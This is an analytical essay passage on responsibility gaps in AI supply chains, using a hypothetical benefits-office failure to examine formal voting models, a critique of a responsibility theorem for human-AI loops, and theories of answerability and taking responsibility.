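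The chain starts with chip designers and manufacturers such as Nvidia and TSMC, followed by cloud companies that rent out computing power. Data suppliers such as Scale AI prepare training data. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train general-purpose models, other firms build products on them, and businesses and public bodies use those products. A single company can have several roles, so the order is often less tidy than this. In one chain on the map, OpenAI supplied models to Microsoft, and ByteDance used them through a licence for Microsoft's cloud service. IBM rents larger models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need them.

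Cen and colleagues checked 50 relationships by hand and confirmed every detail of 45. Of the other five, four had sources they could no longer check and one had the wrong status. The larger limitation is that their map omits private deals and has thinner coverage further from the big model providers, so a small contract between a software firm and a local benefits office might well be missing. The map also shows who supplies whom, but not what each party knows about the risks.

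Suppliers often don't pass knowledge of a risk down the supply chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons. Suppliers may keep the information confidential for commercial reasons, they may not realise they have created a risk, or the risk may come from how several products interact and appear only in use.

*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes hiring software that reads CVs and shows no bias when tested alone, but can contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off score. The vendor cannot see how each employer uses its product, and the employer cannot inspect the vendor's algorithm. Each may believe it is complying with the law.

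New York City requires employers to have such tools audited for bias but puts no duties on vendors, who can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Only 5 percent of employers posted the required reports. The rest may have had other reasons for not posting them, so the figure doesn't show how much the secrecy mattered. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system even if everyone cooperated. Their literature review supports the claim that no one can do this now, but if the parties did cooperate, they could give one auditor access to everything.

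Contracts add to the problem by moving responsibility towards the user. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined the terms of service of AI coding tools and found that several providers give users the rights to the output and make them responsible for using it. Replit warns that generated code may contain errors and accepts no liability for its accuracy. GitHub requires Copilot users to make sure that the tool's suggestions do not break the law or infringe anyone's rights. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) objects to similar terms in generative AI services, because the provider alone determines the model and users often cannot tell which outputs will cause trouble.

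If the companies in the benefits case used terms like these, their positions would be roughly as follows.

| Party | What it knows | What it can change | What it disclaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the general model, but not that this office uses it | The model, and the conditions for using it | The accuracy of outputs and what customers do with them |
| Data firm | Which figures are estimates, but not how other software reads them | Its own agent and how it marks estimates | The suitability of its figures for any particular decision |
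| Integrator | How it set up and tested the claims agents, but not when the data firm changes something | The agents' instructions, and whether they pass on labels | The accuracy of the agents' conclusions |
| Office | What a stopped payment does to a claimant, but not how the product works | Whether to buy it, how fast staff review letters, and when payments stop | Very little, because claimants have not agreed to any terms |

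No party's own row contains enough information to have predicted the failure. The disclaimers all shift liability towards the office, which has the most contact with claimants and the least technical knowledge. A large public body could negotiate better terms than an individual customer, perhaps including warranties or a right to inspect the product. A disclaimer also settles only who pays under the contract. If the integrator knew that its agents dropped labels, it would be to blame whatever the office had signed.

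### One problem or two

Matthias traces the responsibility gap to machines that learn, while Thompson traces the problem of many hands to the number of people involved. Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the AI gap reduces either to many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible as agents in their own right.

Llorca Albareda (2024), in a shorter version of *Uncovering the Gap*, argues that the AI gap arises because no agent has the control that responsibility requires. Where responsibility lies then depends on what kind of agent the AI system is. If it is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, people should think of it as part of a responsible collective. If it is a moral agent that cannot bear responsibility, or not a moral agent at all, responsibility has to lie with the people who made and used it, and because there are many of them, this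 is the problem of many hands. The features that remain specific to AI are the new things people have to be responsible for, such as enormous databases and the criteria used in training, and how numerous and widespread the systems are.

*Diffused responsibility*, an article on AI systems that advise doctors, treats responsibility gaps as the result of managing a spread of responsibility badly, and therefore as something hospitals can prevent. Da Silva thinks that the problem of many hands and responsibility gaps overlap but are not the same. Climate change is a standard case of many hands, but some philosophers say the problem there is that no one has a duty to act, rather than that no one is to blame. And a committee of only three people can produce a responsibility gap through the way it votes.

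We can test the reduction with the benefits office example. Suppose one caseworker builds, trains and runs the whole system herself. She is careful, so the system never stops a payment until it has written to the claimant and waited for a reply. It also learns which letter layouts get the most answers. After several months it produces a new layout that most people answer quickly, but a common screen reader skips the question. A few blind claimants never hear it, do not reply, and lose their payments.

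If the caseworker should have foreseen this, perhaps by limiting the system to layouts she had checked, she is to blame and there is no gap. If she could not have foreseen it, there may be a gap, but the number of contributors doesn't explain it because she is the only person involved. Llorca Albareda could answer that she relied on software libraries and a model that other people had made. But those could all have worked exactly as their makers described, and listing the makers would not identify anyone who knew about the layout or could have prevented what happened. Treating the caseworker and the system as a responsible collective would help only if the system could bear some of the responsibility, and present systems cannot.

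Now suppose the original, larger office uses an ordinary program that doesn't learn. A clerk at the data firm starts estimating missing payslips and puts an "E" after each estimated figure. Years earlier, a programmer at the integrator wrote the import routine to keep only digits, because the figures then contained nothing else. A manager at the office has dropped the warning letter to save postage, believing the data firm confirms every income. The reviewer sees what looks like a confirmed income and approves the letter. Several hundred people lose their payments, as in the first version, and each person involved has some excuse. Matthias's argument doesn't apply, since anyone could read every line of the program. Britain's Horizon accounting software and Australia's Robodebt scheme both did serious harm without machine learning.

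So the reduction fails, although it is right about many real cases. One way to tell the problems apart is to ask whether the parties could have predicted the harm by pooling what they knew. In the office with the ordinary program they could have, because the clerk knew about the "E" and the programmer's code showed what would happen to it. The caseworker had nobody to ask, so she needed better tests or a limit on what the system could change by itself.

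The original benefits case has elements of both. The data firm knew that it was sending estimates. The claims agents treated those figures as final, though no one had written that behavior into them, and the integrator might not have known about it. A notice from the data firm would have given the integrator a reason to test the agents with estimates, which would have revealed the behavior before any letters went out.

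## What formal models prove about outcomes no one answers for

Sharing information would have prevented the failure in the benefits case, but it doesn't close every gap. People who know exactly how a decision procedure works can still produce a result that none of them wanted and none of them seems responsible for. Researchers call an outcome a responsibility void when several people's actions produce it and none of them is responsible for it. To prove which procedures allow voids, they describe each procedure as a game, with participants, the actions open to each, and a rule that turns those actions into an outcome. The proofs depend heavily on what "responsible" means, and researchers define it in different ways.

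### A result that every member opposes

The standard example comes from Philip Pettit. A committee of three employees has to decide whether the staff should give up some pay to buy a safety device. They vote on whether there is a serious danger, whether the device would work and whether the staff could bear the loss, but the rules do not let them vote on the pay cut itself. The cut goes ahead if a majority says yes to each question. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) sets out the votes as follows.

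| Member | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | In favour of the pay cut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result under the rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Each member opposes the cut because they think one condition fails, but each rejects a different condition, so every condition gets two votes out of three. Pettit imagines the spouses of the worst-paid workers coming to complain. All three members can truthfully say that they opposed the cut and could not have foreseen where the procedure would lead. Pettit concludes that the spouses can blame only the group as a whole.

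A benefits office could easily adopt a rule that stops a payment whenever three reviewers, voting on each question separately, find by majority that the income is too high, that the evidence is reliable and that the claimant has had fair notice. Each reviewer might reject a different one of these findings and so think that the payment should continue, but every finding would still pass two to one and the office would stop the payment. The same can happen if the office replaces the reviewers with three AI agents and keeps the rule.

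### A test for each contributor

Braham and van Hees think Pettit reaches his conclusion too quickly. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if and only if she acted autonomously, her conduct was a cause of the outcome, and she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

One formal model defines causation with the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") from legal theory. An action is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it. The model tests whether a person could have done otherwise by comparing the avoidance potential of her options, roughly how likely each was to keep her from being a cause. She is responsible if a reasonable alternative had a higher avoidance potential than what she did.

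The agent need not have been able to prevent the outcome. In one example, two snipers shoot the same victim at the same moment, and the second would have fired whatever the first did. The first sniper could not have saved the victim, but he could have avoided being one of the killers.

The test also works when three reviewers vote on whether to stop a payment and two votes are enough to stop it. All three vote to stop it, and the claimant turns out to have been entitled to the money. Each reviewer can say the payment would have been stopped without her vote, a version of the excuse that Thompson rejected. But the first and second reviewers' votes were together sufficient to stop the payment, and the second vote alone was not. The first reviewer's vote was therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so were the other two.

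She could have voted to continue the payment. That vote could not have been a cause of the payment stopping, so its avoidance potential is 1. By voting to stop it, she would avoid being a cause only if both of the others voted to continue. If she thought each of them was equally likely to vote either way, independently of the other, the avoidance potential of her actual vote is ½ × ½, or ¼. Voting to continue was a reasonable alternative and much less likely to contribute to the harm, so she is responsible, and so are the other two.

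The model leaves out the reviewer's ignorance, which was the most important excuse in the original benefits case. It assumes that people know the outcome of every combination of actions and are uncertain only about what others will do. A formal finding that the reviewer was a cause and had an alternative would therefore not make her culpable.

On Pettit's committee, every yes vote was necessary for its majority, so all three members were causes of the pay cut. Each could have avoided being a cause by voting no on all three questions, but member A would then have had to deny a danger she believed in. Braham and van Hees said in 2009 that the verdict depends on whether it is reasonable to expect this of her. If it is, all three members are responsible; otherwise, Pettit is right and there is a responsibility void. They were more reluctant to expect misreporting from people chosen for their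 expertise. In a later paper they took the firmer view that voting strategically is a reasonable option and the committee therefore produces no void.

Their earlier position seems better for a benefits office. A reviewer who calls good evidence unreliable to get the right result also spoils the record for everyone who uses it later. A better answer to Pettit is that the members could have changed the rules, for example by adding a final vote on the pay cut itself. Braham and van Hees allow for this, noting that a committee member may become responsible once the model includes how the committee came about. Pettit's members say they could not have foreseen what their procedure would do, which is a fair excuse the first time but not once the organisation has seen it happen.

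### Voids or fragmentation

Can any procedure rule out voids completely? Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, the later paper, consider three properties that a procedure might have:

- **No dictator.** Nobody can force every possible outcome.
- **Completeness.** For every feature of the outcome, at least one person is responsible.
- **Uniformity.** Everyone who is responsible for some feature of the outcome is responsible for the same features.

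A formal proof shows that if there are at least three possible outcomes, any complete and uniform procedure has a dictator. A procedure without a dictator can therefore rule out voids only if it sometimes makes different people responsible for different features of the outcome, which is called fragmentation.

One example is a hiring committee choosing between Alice, Ben and Charlie. Alice and Ben work on social choice theory, and Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, and the chair breaks it in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, but not for its hiring a man. The reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

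Something similar happens if the three benefits reviewers can continue a payment, reduce it or stop it, and the senior reviewer's vote breaks ties. If the senior reviewer votes to stop it, the second to reduce it and the third to continue it, the payment stops. The second reviewer is responsible for the claimant losing money, because a vote to continue would have been less likely to contribute to that. But if she thought her colleagues were equally likely to vote for any option, she is not responsible for the claimant losing the whole payment, because no other vote would have been less likely to contribute to stopping it. The theorem does not apply when the only options are to stop or continue. Majority voting then has all three properties, as long as each reviewer thinks a colleague might vote the same way as she does.

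The proof assumes a complete and uniform procedure, under which anyone responsible for one feature of the outcome is responsible for all of them. A person who did as much as she could for outcome *x* did as little as she could for "anything but *x*", so she is not responsible for that feature. If the outcome is not *x*, she is therefore responsible for none of it, and only people who pushed for the actual outcome can be responsible. Braham and van Hees use this to show that if a group gets *x* while everyone else pushes for other outcomes, the group can force *x* whatever the others do.

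Suppose the smallest group that can force *x* has more than one member. One member pushes for *y* while the rest of the group still pushes for *x* and everyone outside it pushes for *z*. The outcome cannot be *z*, because then the outsiders could force *z* although the group can force *x*. It cannot be *x*, because then a smaller group could force *x*. So it is *y*, and that one member can force *y* alone. A further step shows that she can also force *x* alone, which contradicts the assumption. Every outcome therefore has one person who can force it, and it must be the same person each time, since two people cannot force different outcomes at once.

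The theorem has limits, which Braham and van Hees mostly acknowledge. It shows that some combination of actions produces a void or fragmentation, but that combination may be unlikely. It counts every feature of an outcome, including ones nobody cares about, such as whether the new colleague is bald, although they point out that the proof does not need all of them. It also assumes that the action most likely to contribute to an outcome is always the least likely to contribute to its opposite, and they admit that it may be hard to establish exactly when this holds.

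They would accept fragmentation over dictators or voids, because dictators are undesirable and often impossible, and voids let culpable managers escape responsibility. Fragmentation also has drawbacks. People can argue endlessly about which features matter most, and their responsibility can become separated from their values. In the 2000 US presidential election, Ralph Nader's voters in Florida and New Hampshire were, on this account, responsible for George W. Bush winning. If they had voted for Al Gore instead, they would have been responsible for Nader losing.

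Fragmentation seems to be a minor drawback for AI supply chains. If the data firm is responsible for sending estimates and the integrator for software that ignored the label, an investigator can examine two specific faults without having to decide which firm caused "the failure".

Voids are harder to dismiss when people have to coordinate. In another example from the same paper, two friends have agreed to meet but forgotten to say whether they mean Grand Central Station or Café Central. Each picks one, and they miss each other. Neither had an option less likely to lead to this, so neither is responsible. Two suppliers could fail in the same way if they independently choose how to mark estimated figures and their software loses the marks whenever the choices differ. But the void disappears if the model also lets them ask each other first. Anyone who uses such a model to excuse the suppliers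 has to explain why it omits that option.

### Acting in turn

Coordination is easier if people act one after another and can see what the others have done. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, study procedures in which each participant acts once, in a fixed order, knowing all the earlier actions. Under their definition, which is stricter than Braham and van Hees's, a participant is responsible for a harm only if she could have prevented it whatever the people after her did. There is a gap if nobody meets this condition, and diffusion if more than one person does. They count diffusion as a fault because people who share responsibility can each leave it to the others to act, or blame one another afterwards.

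They illustrate this with a dance team, Ann, Bob and Charles, who must send a woman and a man in matching colours to an opening ceremony. If they choose their costumes separately and nobody matches, the organisers disqualify the team. None of the three could have guaranteed a match, so there is a responsibility gap. If Ann chooses first, then Bob, then Charles, either man can match her. This closes the gap, but both men are responsible if the team is disqualified. If the men choose first and Ann last, she can always match one of them, and she alone is responsible if she doesn't. The best order therefore gives the last choice to the person who can always prevent disqualification.

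Sometimes a responsibility gap remains whatever order people decide in. In many American states, a prisoner on death row can get clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose the board refuses, then the governor does too, and a DNA test later shows that the prisoner was innocent. The board could not have guaranteed his survival, because the governor might have refused anyway. Once the board had refused, the governor could not save him. The same gap exists if the governor decides first.

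Jiang and Naumov also study how hard it is to check a procedure for these faults. To show that a procedure has no gap, one must show that for every harmful combination of actions, there is a participant who had an action that would have prevented the harm for every choice the later participants could make. Computer scientists rank problems by how often they alternate between "for every" and "there is", and this pattern puts the problem in a class called Π₃. Jiang and Naumov prove that it is among the hardest in that class. Checking for diffusion is one level easier, in Π₂. To their surprise, checking that a procedure has neither fault is also in Π₂, so checking for both faults together is easier than checking for gaps alone.

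These worst-case results apply to procedures described by a compact formula. With two options each, three reviewers have eight combinations of votes, few enough to check by hand, but thirty AI agents have more than a billion. Jiang and Naumov conclude that designers cannot rely on trying procedures until one passes, and will need ingenuity. They leave the design work to future research.

They do report an earlier result by Naumov and Jia Tao on procedures in which everyone acts at once in each of several rounds, with full information. Such a procedure has no gaps if and only if, however events unfold, one participant can at some step guarantee either outcome. Naumov and Tao call this an elected dictatorship. An office could create one by giving a single official the final say on each payment. But the result assumes that the official knows everything that has happened up to that point, which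 the reviewer in the benefits case did not.

### Responsibility for the gap

When no one is responsible for a harm, someone may still be responsible for that gap. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) call this second-order responsibility. If a reviewer fails to read a conference paper assigned to her, she is responsible. If nobody assigned the paper to a reviewer, there is a gap, and the programme committee chair is responsible for it. If the chair is ill and nobody has appointed a replacement, there is a second-order gap, and the search for someone responsible moves up another level.

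A participant has second-order responsibility if the result falls in the gap and she had an action that would have guaranteed that it did not. Suppose the three benefits reviewers vote in turn, two votes are enough to stop a payment, and all three vote to stop it. On the strict definition, nobody is responsible. The first reviewer could not have guaranteed that the payment continued, because the other two might have stopped it. The second could not have guaranteed it either, because the third might still have cast the second vote to stop it. The third could not have changed the result, because the first two votes had already stopped the payment. But if the second reviewer had voted to continue, the payment would have stopped only if the third then voted to stop it, and in that case the third would have been responsible. So the second reviewer could have prevented the gap. The first could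 also have prevented it by voting to continue, so both have second-order responsibility.

Jiang and Naumov prove that this search always ends. If *n* participants each act once in turn, and some combination of actions would have avoided the harm, then for every harmful combination at least one person is responsible at some level from 1 to *n*. Checking whether the first *d* levels are enough gets harder as *d* rises, and this problem is in the class Π with index 2*d* + 1. Responsibility could instead be assigned to the smallest group that could together have prevented the harm. Jiang and Naumov prefer the higher-order approach because it usually identifies particular people, whereas members of a group can blame one another. The reviewers show that the higher-order approach can still identify more than one person.

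The approach fits Thompson's proposal for overseers. The manager who could have made someone responsible for the link between the agents, and did not, is responsible in much the same way as the chair who assigned no reviewer. The theorem is a weaker guide to blame than it may seem, because its strict definition of responsibility can differ from ordinary judgment. In its main example, three factories each hold 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms are enough to kill the fish in a river. Factory A dumps first and kills them all. Most people would say that A killed the fish, but on the strict definition A has only third-order responsibility, because B or C might have killed them anyway.

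Braham and van Hees would agree with most people that A is responsible, because A's dumping was sufficient on its own and A would not have been a cause if it had kept its waste. By their test, the board and the governor are also both responsible for the execution, and all three reviewers are responsible for the stopped payment. Many of the gaps in Jiang and Naumov's examples therefore come from requiring a person to be able to guarantee a good result. This requirement is too strong for ordinary blame, since it excuses anyone who does harm that somebody else might have done later. But if the dance team's members choose their costumes separately and regard all colours as equally likely, nobody is responsible under either definition.

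### A theorem about people and AI agents

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) announce the stronger result that assigning responsibility is mathematically impossible in some groups of people and AI agents. They model a group as a network in which each participant can influence certain others. Their theorem concerns loops that contain at least one person and one AI agent. The original benefits case has no loop, because information went only one way, from the data firm to the letters. If the reviewer's approvals had also gone back to the data firm, and its agent had learned from them which estimates the office would accept, then that agent, a claims agent and the reviewer would have formed a loop.

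The theorem rests on four axioms about how to divide responsibility for an outcome into shares:

1. **Attributability.** Only participants whose actions had a causal effect on the outcome have a share.
2. **Foreseeability bound.** No participant's share is larger than the probability of the outcome, given what she did and what she knew.
3. **Non-vacuity.** At least one participant's share reaches some fixed minimum.
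4. **Completeness.** The shares add up to exactly 1.

Braham and van Hees use "completeness" for something weaker, that somebody is responsible for each feature of the outcome.

Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI agent's independence by its "compound autonomy", the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is how often the agent acts in ways its supervisor would not approve, and the second is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. An agent with values of 0.9 and 0.8 has a compound autonomy of 0.72. The theorem uses the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents in the loop.

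The loop of three has a compound autonomy of 0.72. Some outcomes depend only on its members, so by the first axiom nobody else can have a share of the responsibility. By a lemma, no member's probability for such an outcome is higher than 1 minus the compound autonomy, or 0.28, and by the second axiom this is also the largest share anyone can have. The three shares therefore total at most 0.84, but under the fourth axiom they must add up to 1, so at least 0.16 of the responsibility belongs to no one.

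For a loop of *n* members with compound autonomy Λ, the unassigned remainder is 1 − *n*(1 − Λ). It is positive whenever Λ is higher than 1 − 1/*n*, which is about 0.67 for a loop of three. If a network contains several mixed loops, *n* is the size of the smallest. The contradiction does not depend on the third axiom.

Tibebu and Shemtaga give two examples, using illustrative figures rather than measurements. A hospital system has a compound autonomy of 0.175, well below the threshold, and a trading system has one of 0.621, just below it. Raising the trading system's compound autonomy to 0.70 leaves 10 percent of the responsibility unassigned. Tibebu and Shemtaga also simulated 3,000 random groups, all of which behaved as the formulas predict, but they acknowledge that this checks only that the model is consistent with itself.

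They say that more transparency or auditing cannot remove the problem if autonomy stays fixed. But they concede in their proof that transparency tools reduce autonomy as they define it, because the tools give the supervisor more of the agent's information. A benefits office that could see which incomes were estimates might therefore fall below the threshold without restricting what its agents do.

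### Where the theorem goes wrong

If the loop has ten members and the same compound autonomy of 0.72, the contradiction disappears. Each member can have a share of up to 0.28, so together they can take up to 2.8, far more than the 1 required. The paper gives thresholds of 0.5 for two members, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten, and advises organisations to avoid small loops. Each new member therefore adds room for more responsibility, whereas Thompson's problem of many hands gets worse as more people contribute. The theorem also raises no difficulty for a network without loops, however many people it contains, yet the office whose ordinary program dropped the "E" had no loop and was a clear case of many hands.

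The second axiom causes a problem even when there is only one person, no AI system and no loop. Suppose a man fires a gun into the air for fun, knowing there is a 1 percent chance of killing somebody, and kills a neighbour. His share of the responsibility cannot be more than 0.01, but the shares must add up to 1, so the axioms leave 99 percent of the responsibility for the death unassigned.

Tibebu and Shemtaga say that their axioms can all be satisfied below the threshold, and at any level of autonomy where there is no mixed loop, but the man with the gun is a counterexample. Their proof needs the participants' probabilities to add up to at least 1, a requirement they base on the NESS test. But that test concerns which conditions were together sufficient for an outcome, not how likely anyone thought the outcome was. In one of their illustrations, a hundred participants each give an outcome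 a probability of 0.01, so that their shares can add up to 1. These rules therefore allow a hundred people who each took a 1 percent risk to be fully responsible between them, but not one person who took the same risk alone.

The lemma that limits each member's probability to 1 minus the compound autonomy also does not follow from its proof. The proof shows at most that members have little information about one another, which does not prevent them from giving the outcome a high probability. A supervisor may have no idea what an agent believes and still know that it makes a harmful decision nine times out of ten. The lemma omits the ordinary probability of the outcome, which an inequality in the paper's appendix includes. The theorem therefore does not establish its conclusion for common harms, and for rare harms its axioms conflict even without any AI.

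It is still true that if people deserve blame only in proportion to how likely the harm was, and the blame must add up to the whole harm, then unlikely harms will always leave some of the blame unassigned. Thompson and Da Silva describe this shortfall, which is a reason to reject the second axiom. The man with the gun is to blame for the death because he knowingly took an unjustified risk, and the low probability does not reduce his share to 1 percent. The fourth axiom is also open to question. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that the threshold would rise if it were enough to assign, say, 80 percent of the responsibility. For three members it would be about 0.73, and the loop at 0.72 would pass.

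The law does not follow all four axioms either. Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, violates the foreseeability bound because whoever caused the harm may have to pay for all of it, however unlikely it was. Joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the full amount from any one of several wrongdoers, can violate the same bound. It also violates completeness as Tibebu and Shemtaga define it, since two defendants who each owe the whole sum have shares that add up to 2. They cite this doctrine in support of their completeness axiom, and it does show that courts try not to leave victims with part of the loss, but courts do so by letting the shares overlap.

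## Responsibility without control or fault

The law can make several people each liable for an entire loss. Some philosophers think moral responsibility can overlap in the same way, and that people can be responsible for a harm without having controlled it or been at fault. If so, there are fewer responsibility gaps than Matthias supposed. Others accept that gaps may exist but doubt that they matter. These positions are easiest to compare in the version of the benefits case where everyone took reasonable care.

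### Owing someone an answer

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Matthias and Sparrow looked for somebody who deserves blame or punishment and found nobody. Tigard thinks they overlooked other ways in which people hold one another responsible. He draws on the philosophers Gary Watson and David Shoemaker, who distinguish answerability, or owing others an explanation, from accountability and attributability. *Owning Decisions* (2024) describes accountability as reacting to misconduct with blame or sanctions. An action is attributable to a person if it expresses something about her, such as a character trait.

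Tigard argues that even when people blame or punish someone, they often care less about making him suffer than about getting him to learn from his mistake. His companion paper, *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, gives the example of someone who is upset by a friend's carelessness and says so to get an apology and more careful behaviour in future. People harmed by a machine can make similar demands. *Find the Gap* (2024) directs these demands to the people who design and use the machine because, unlike the machine, they can understand moral reasons.

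The claimants could therefore ask the office why it relied on the data firm's figures, and insist that in future it wait for a reply before stopping anyone's payments. That would give them answerability and some active responsibility. But Da Silva points out that answers can leave a gap in culpability. A woman who lost her flat because of the letters might understand exactly what went wrong and still think someone should be punished for it. Tigard shows that the gap doesn't extend to every kind of responsibility, but not that there is no gap. Attributability may also be missing. The reviewer approved the software's conclusions without seeing how it had produced them, so her approval reveals little about her judgement.

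It is easier to get an answer than to find a culprit, partly because a person can ask for an answer before knowing who had control. Van de Poel and Sand (2023) point out in *Responsibility beyond Control* that a woman whose companion suddenly slaps her may ask him why. She is right to ask, even if it turns out that he has a condition that causes such movements and she shouldn't blame him.

### Answering for bad luck

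Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), goes further and argues that people can owe an answer for pure bad luck. On his account, a person is morally answerable for a harm if both of these are true:

1. she caused the harm or contributed to it;
2. she already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

A person can be answerable even if she has not broken the relevant obligation. Kiener calls this strict answerability, by analogy with strict liability in law. She can still escape blame by showing that she took proper care.

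Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver, driving carefully, runs over a child through bad luck. He caused the death, and like every driver he had an obligation to prevent accidents, so he owes the child's parents an answer, which can be short. He can tell them how it happened, assure them that he took care, and acknowledge his part in it. Kiener thinks the parents are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know it.

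The argument starts from an idea of the legal philosopher John Gardner. If someone fails to do what she had reason to do, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A father who cannot take his children to the beach today ought to take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The lorry driver took every precaution that others could expect of him, but his precautions did not prevent the death. If he dismissed it as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would show the parents disrespect and hurt them further. Answering them avoids this, so it is part of the next best thing. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, but does not claim to have proved it.

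Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. The driver endorses no reason for hitting a child and has no grounds for driving differently in future, so Shoemaker concludes that the driver is not answerable. One could also agree that the driver owes the parents an explanation, but hold that the accident creates this new duty without making him responsible for the accident. That is probably the best reply to Kiener, but it would make little difference to the parents, who could demand an answer either way.

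Kiener then replaces the lorry driver with the many people behind an autonomous vehicle. In one example, Carol has written software that speeds the vehicle up when its sensors detect a clear road, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the vehicle speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan both contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against crashes, so each is answerable for the whole of it.

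The same applies to any testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants whose work contributed. A small contribution may weaken someone's obligation to answer but doesn't remove it. People whose work did not actually contribute are not answerable. For example, Carol might instead have designed a faulty backup system that would have made the vehicle speed up if a glitch in Dan's settings had not done so first. In that case, only Dan would have to answer.

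On this view, each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people become involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga assumed roughly the opposite when they required everyone's shares to add up to exactly 1. Kiener concludes that AI produces too much responsibility rather than too little, and that this creates a dilemma because making everyone answer is impractical, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

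In the benefits case, the people who set up the data firm's agent, the integrator's designers and testers, the managers who bought the product and the reviewer all owe answers. It is less clear whether the developer's engineers do. Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses AI must guard against the risks normally associated with that activity. Wrongly stopped housing payments hardly seem a normal risk of training a general-purpose model, but they do seem a normal risk of building systems that other firms will use to make decisions about people. Whether the engineers had to guard against this risk therefore depends on how one describes their activity, much as foreseeability depended on how one described the harm.

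The dilemma looks less serious in this case than Kiener suggests. He accepts that people with more responsibility may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it can be right to approach them first. He also admits that theories of causation disagree about whose contribution is larger. But the claimants have a better reason to start with the office, which owed them the payments and decided to stop paying. The office can then question its suppliers.

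Some critics will say that a gap in blame remains. Kiener replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is both needed and missing. Once a fair system makes people answer for harm, he sees no further need for blame unless their answers reveal that someone was at fault. He challenges those who believe in the gap to explain what other purpose blame would serve.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest that people have less reason to take care if they can legitimately escape blame. An engineer who expects at worst to explain herself may test less thoroughly than one who could lose her job. Kiener thinks that answerability also encourages care, but he offers no evidence. If everyone in the benefits case was careful, the claimants will hear several organisations say they did their best. The answers are worth having mainly because the claimants cannot know in advance that everyone was careful,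 and asking how the integrator tested its product might well reveal that it was careless.

### Taking responsibility

The philosopher David Enoch argues that the lorry driver is not responsible when the accident happens, but that he can take responsibility by an act of will, and ought to. Kiener once made a similar argument about autonomous weapons, that suitably placed people could become responsible for the harm by declaring themselves responsible. The objection is that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. Kiener now has a better reply, which is that many people were already answerable. Someone who volunteers gives the others permission to hold her answerable, so singling her out is no longer unjust.

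The head of the benefits office could do this for the claimants. She would then have to find out what happened to the label on the estimates and tell the claimants. Otherwise her declaration would be as empty as those Thompson criticised political leaders for making.

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) tries to explain why particular people ought to take responsibility for harm done by someone or something else. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner, the parents should apologise and help clean up, even though they did not pour the gravy and may have done nothing wrong. They would be failing as parents if they merely scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might. Goetze calls this relationship moral entanglement. A person is morally entangled with someone or something else if it is unclear where her own agency ends and the other's behaviour begins.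 If the other does harm, she has reason to do much of what a culprit ought to do, such as apologising and making amends.

Software developers are entangled with their systems in this sense. They choose the training data, set the goals and decide when training is complete, so their intentions shape behaviour they did not foresee. When a system harms someone, Goetze thinks its developers should apologise, explain what happened, offer compensation where possible and change the system. The people who deployed it have similar duties, and both groups can have these duties without being to blame. The same relationship lets developers take some credit when a system does good, as the owner of a heroic dog might. Goetze sets aside strict liability because it determines who pays but not how others should judge or treat that person.

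The integrator's engineers would therefore have to explain the missing label to the claimants and repair the software, even if no reasonable test would have revealed the defect. Victims would get some of what they want from a culprit, but would still have nobody they could fairly resent.

Goetze's account is weakest in how it measures the strength of these duties. Goetze holds that they are stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity, which is why parents owe more for their children than citizens do for their countries. But suppose two engineers wrote the faulty code together. One sees software as her vocation, and the other is a contractor who hardly cares about it. It would be odd if the first owed the claimants more. Goetze could reply that both are professionals and best placed to anticipate and correct such faults. That is a good reason to give them the duty, but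 Goetze criticises professional codes of conduct for relying on this same reason, because being in a good position to help does not show that someone is responsible.

People can also take responsibility before any harm occurs. Van de Poel and Sand think someone may reasonably take responsibility for something she doesn't yet control and then try to gain control over it, as Greta Thunberg did with climate change. Following the political theorist Robert Goodin, they say that a person who takes responsibility has to satisfy herself that some process will bring about the right result, check from time to time that it still works, and change or replace it if it doesn't.

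An analyst at the benefits office could take active responsibility for the link between the claims agents and the data firm's agent. At first she could not see the messages between them, but she could press for access, notice of changes and a monthly test. This might have prevented the letters, but it would not give the claimants anyone to blame for letters already sent. Van de Poel and Sand also say that taking on such responsibilities is often admirable rather than required, so an office that wants someone to watch the link should make it part of someone's job.

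### Companies and AI systems as responsible agents

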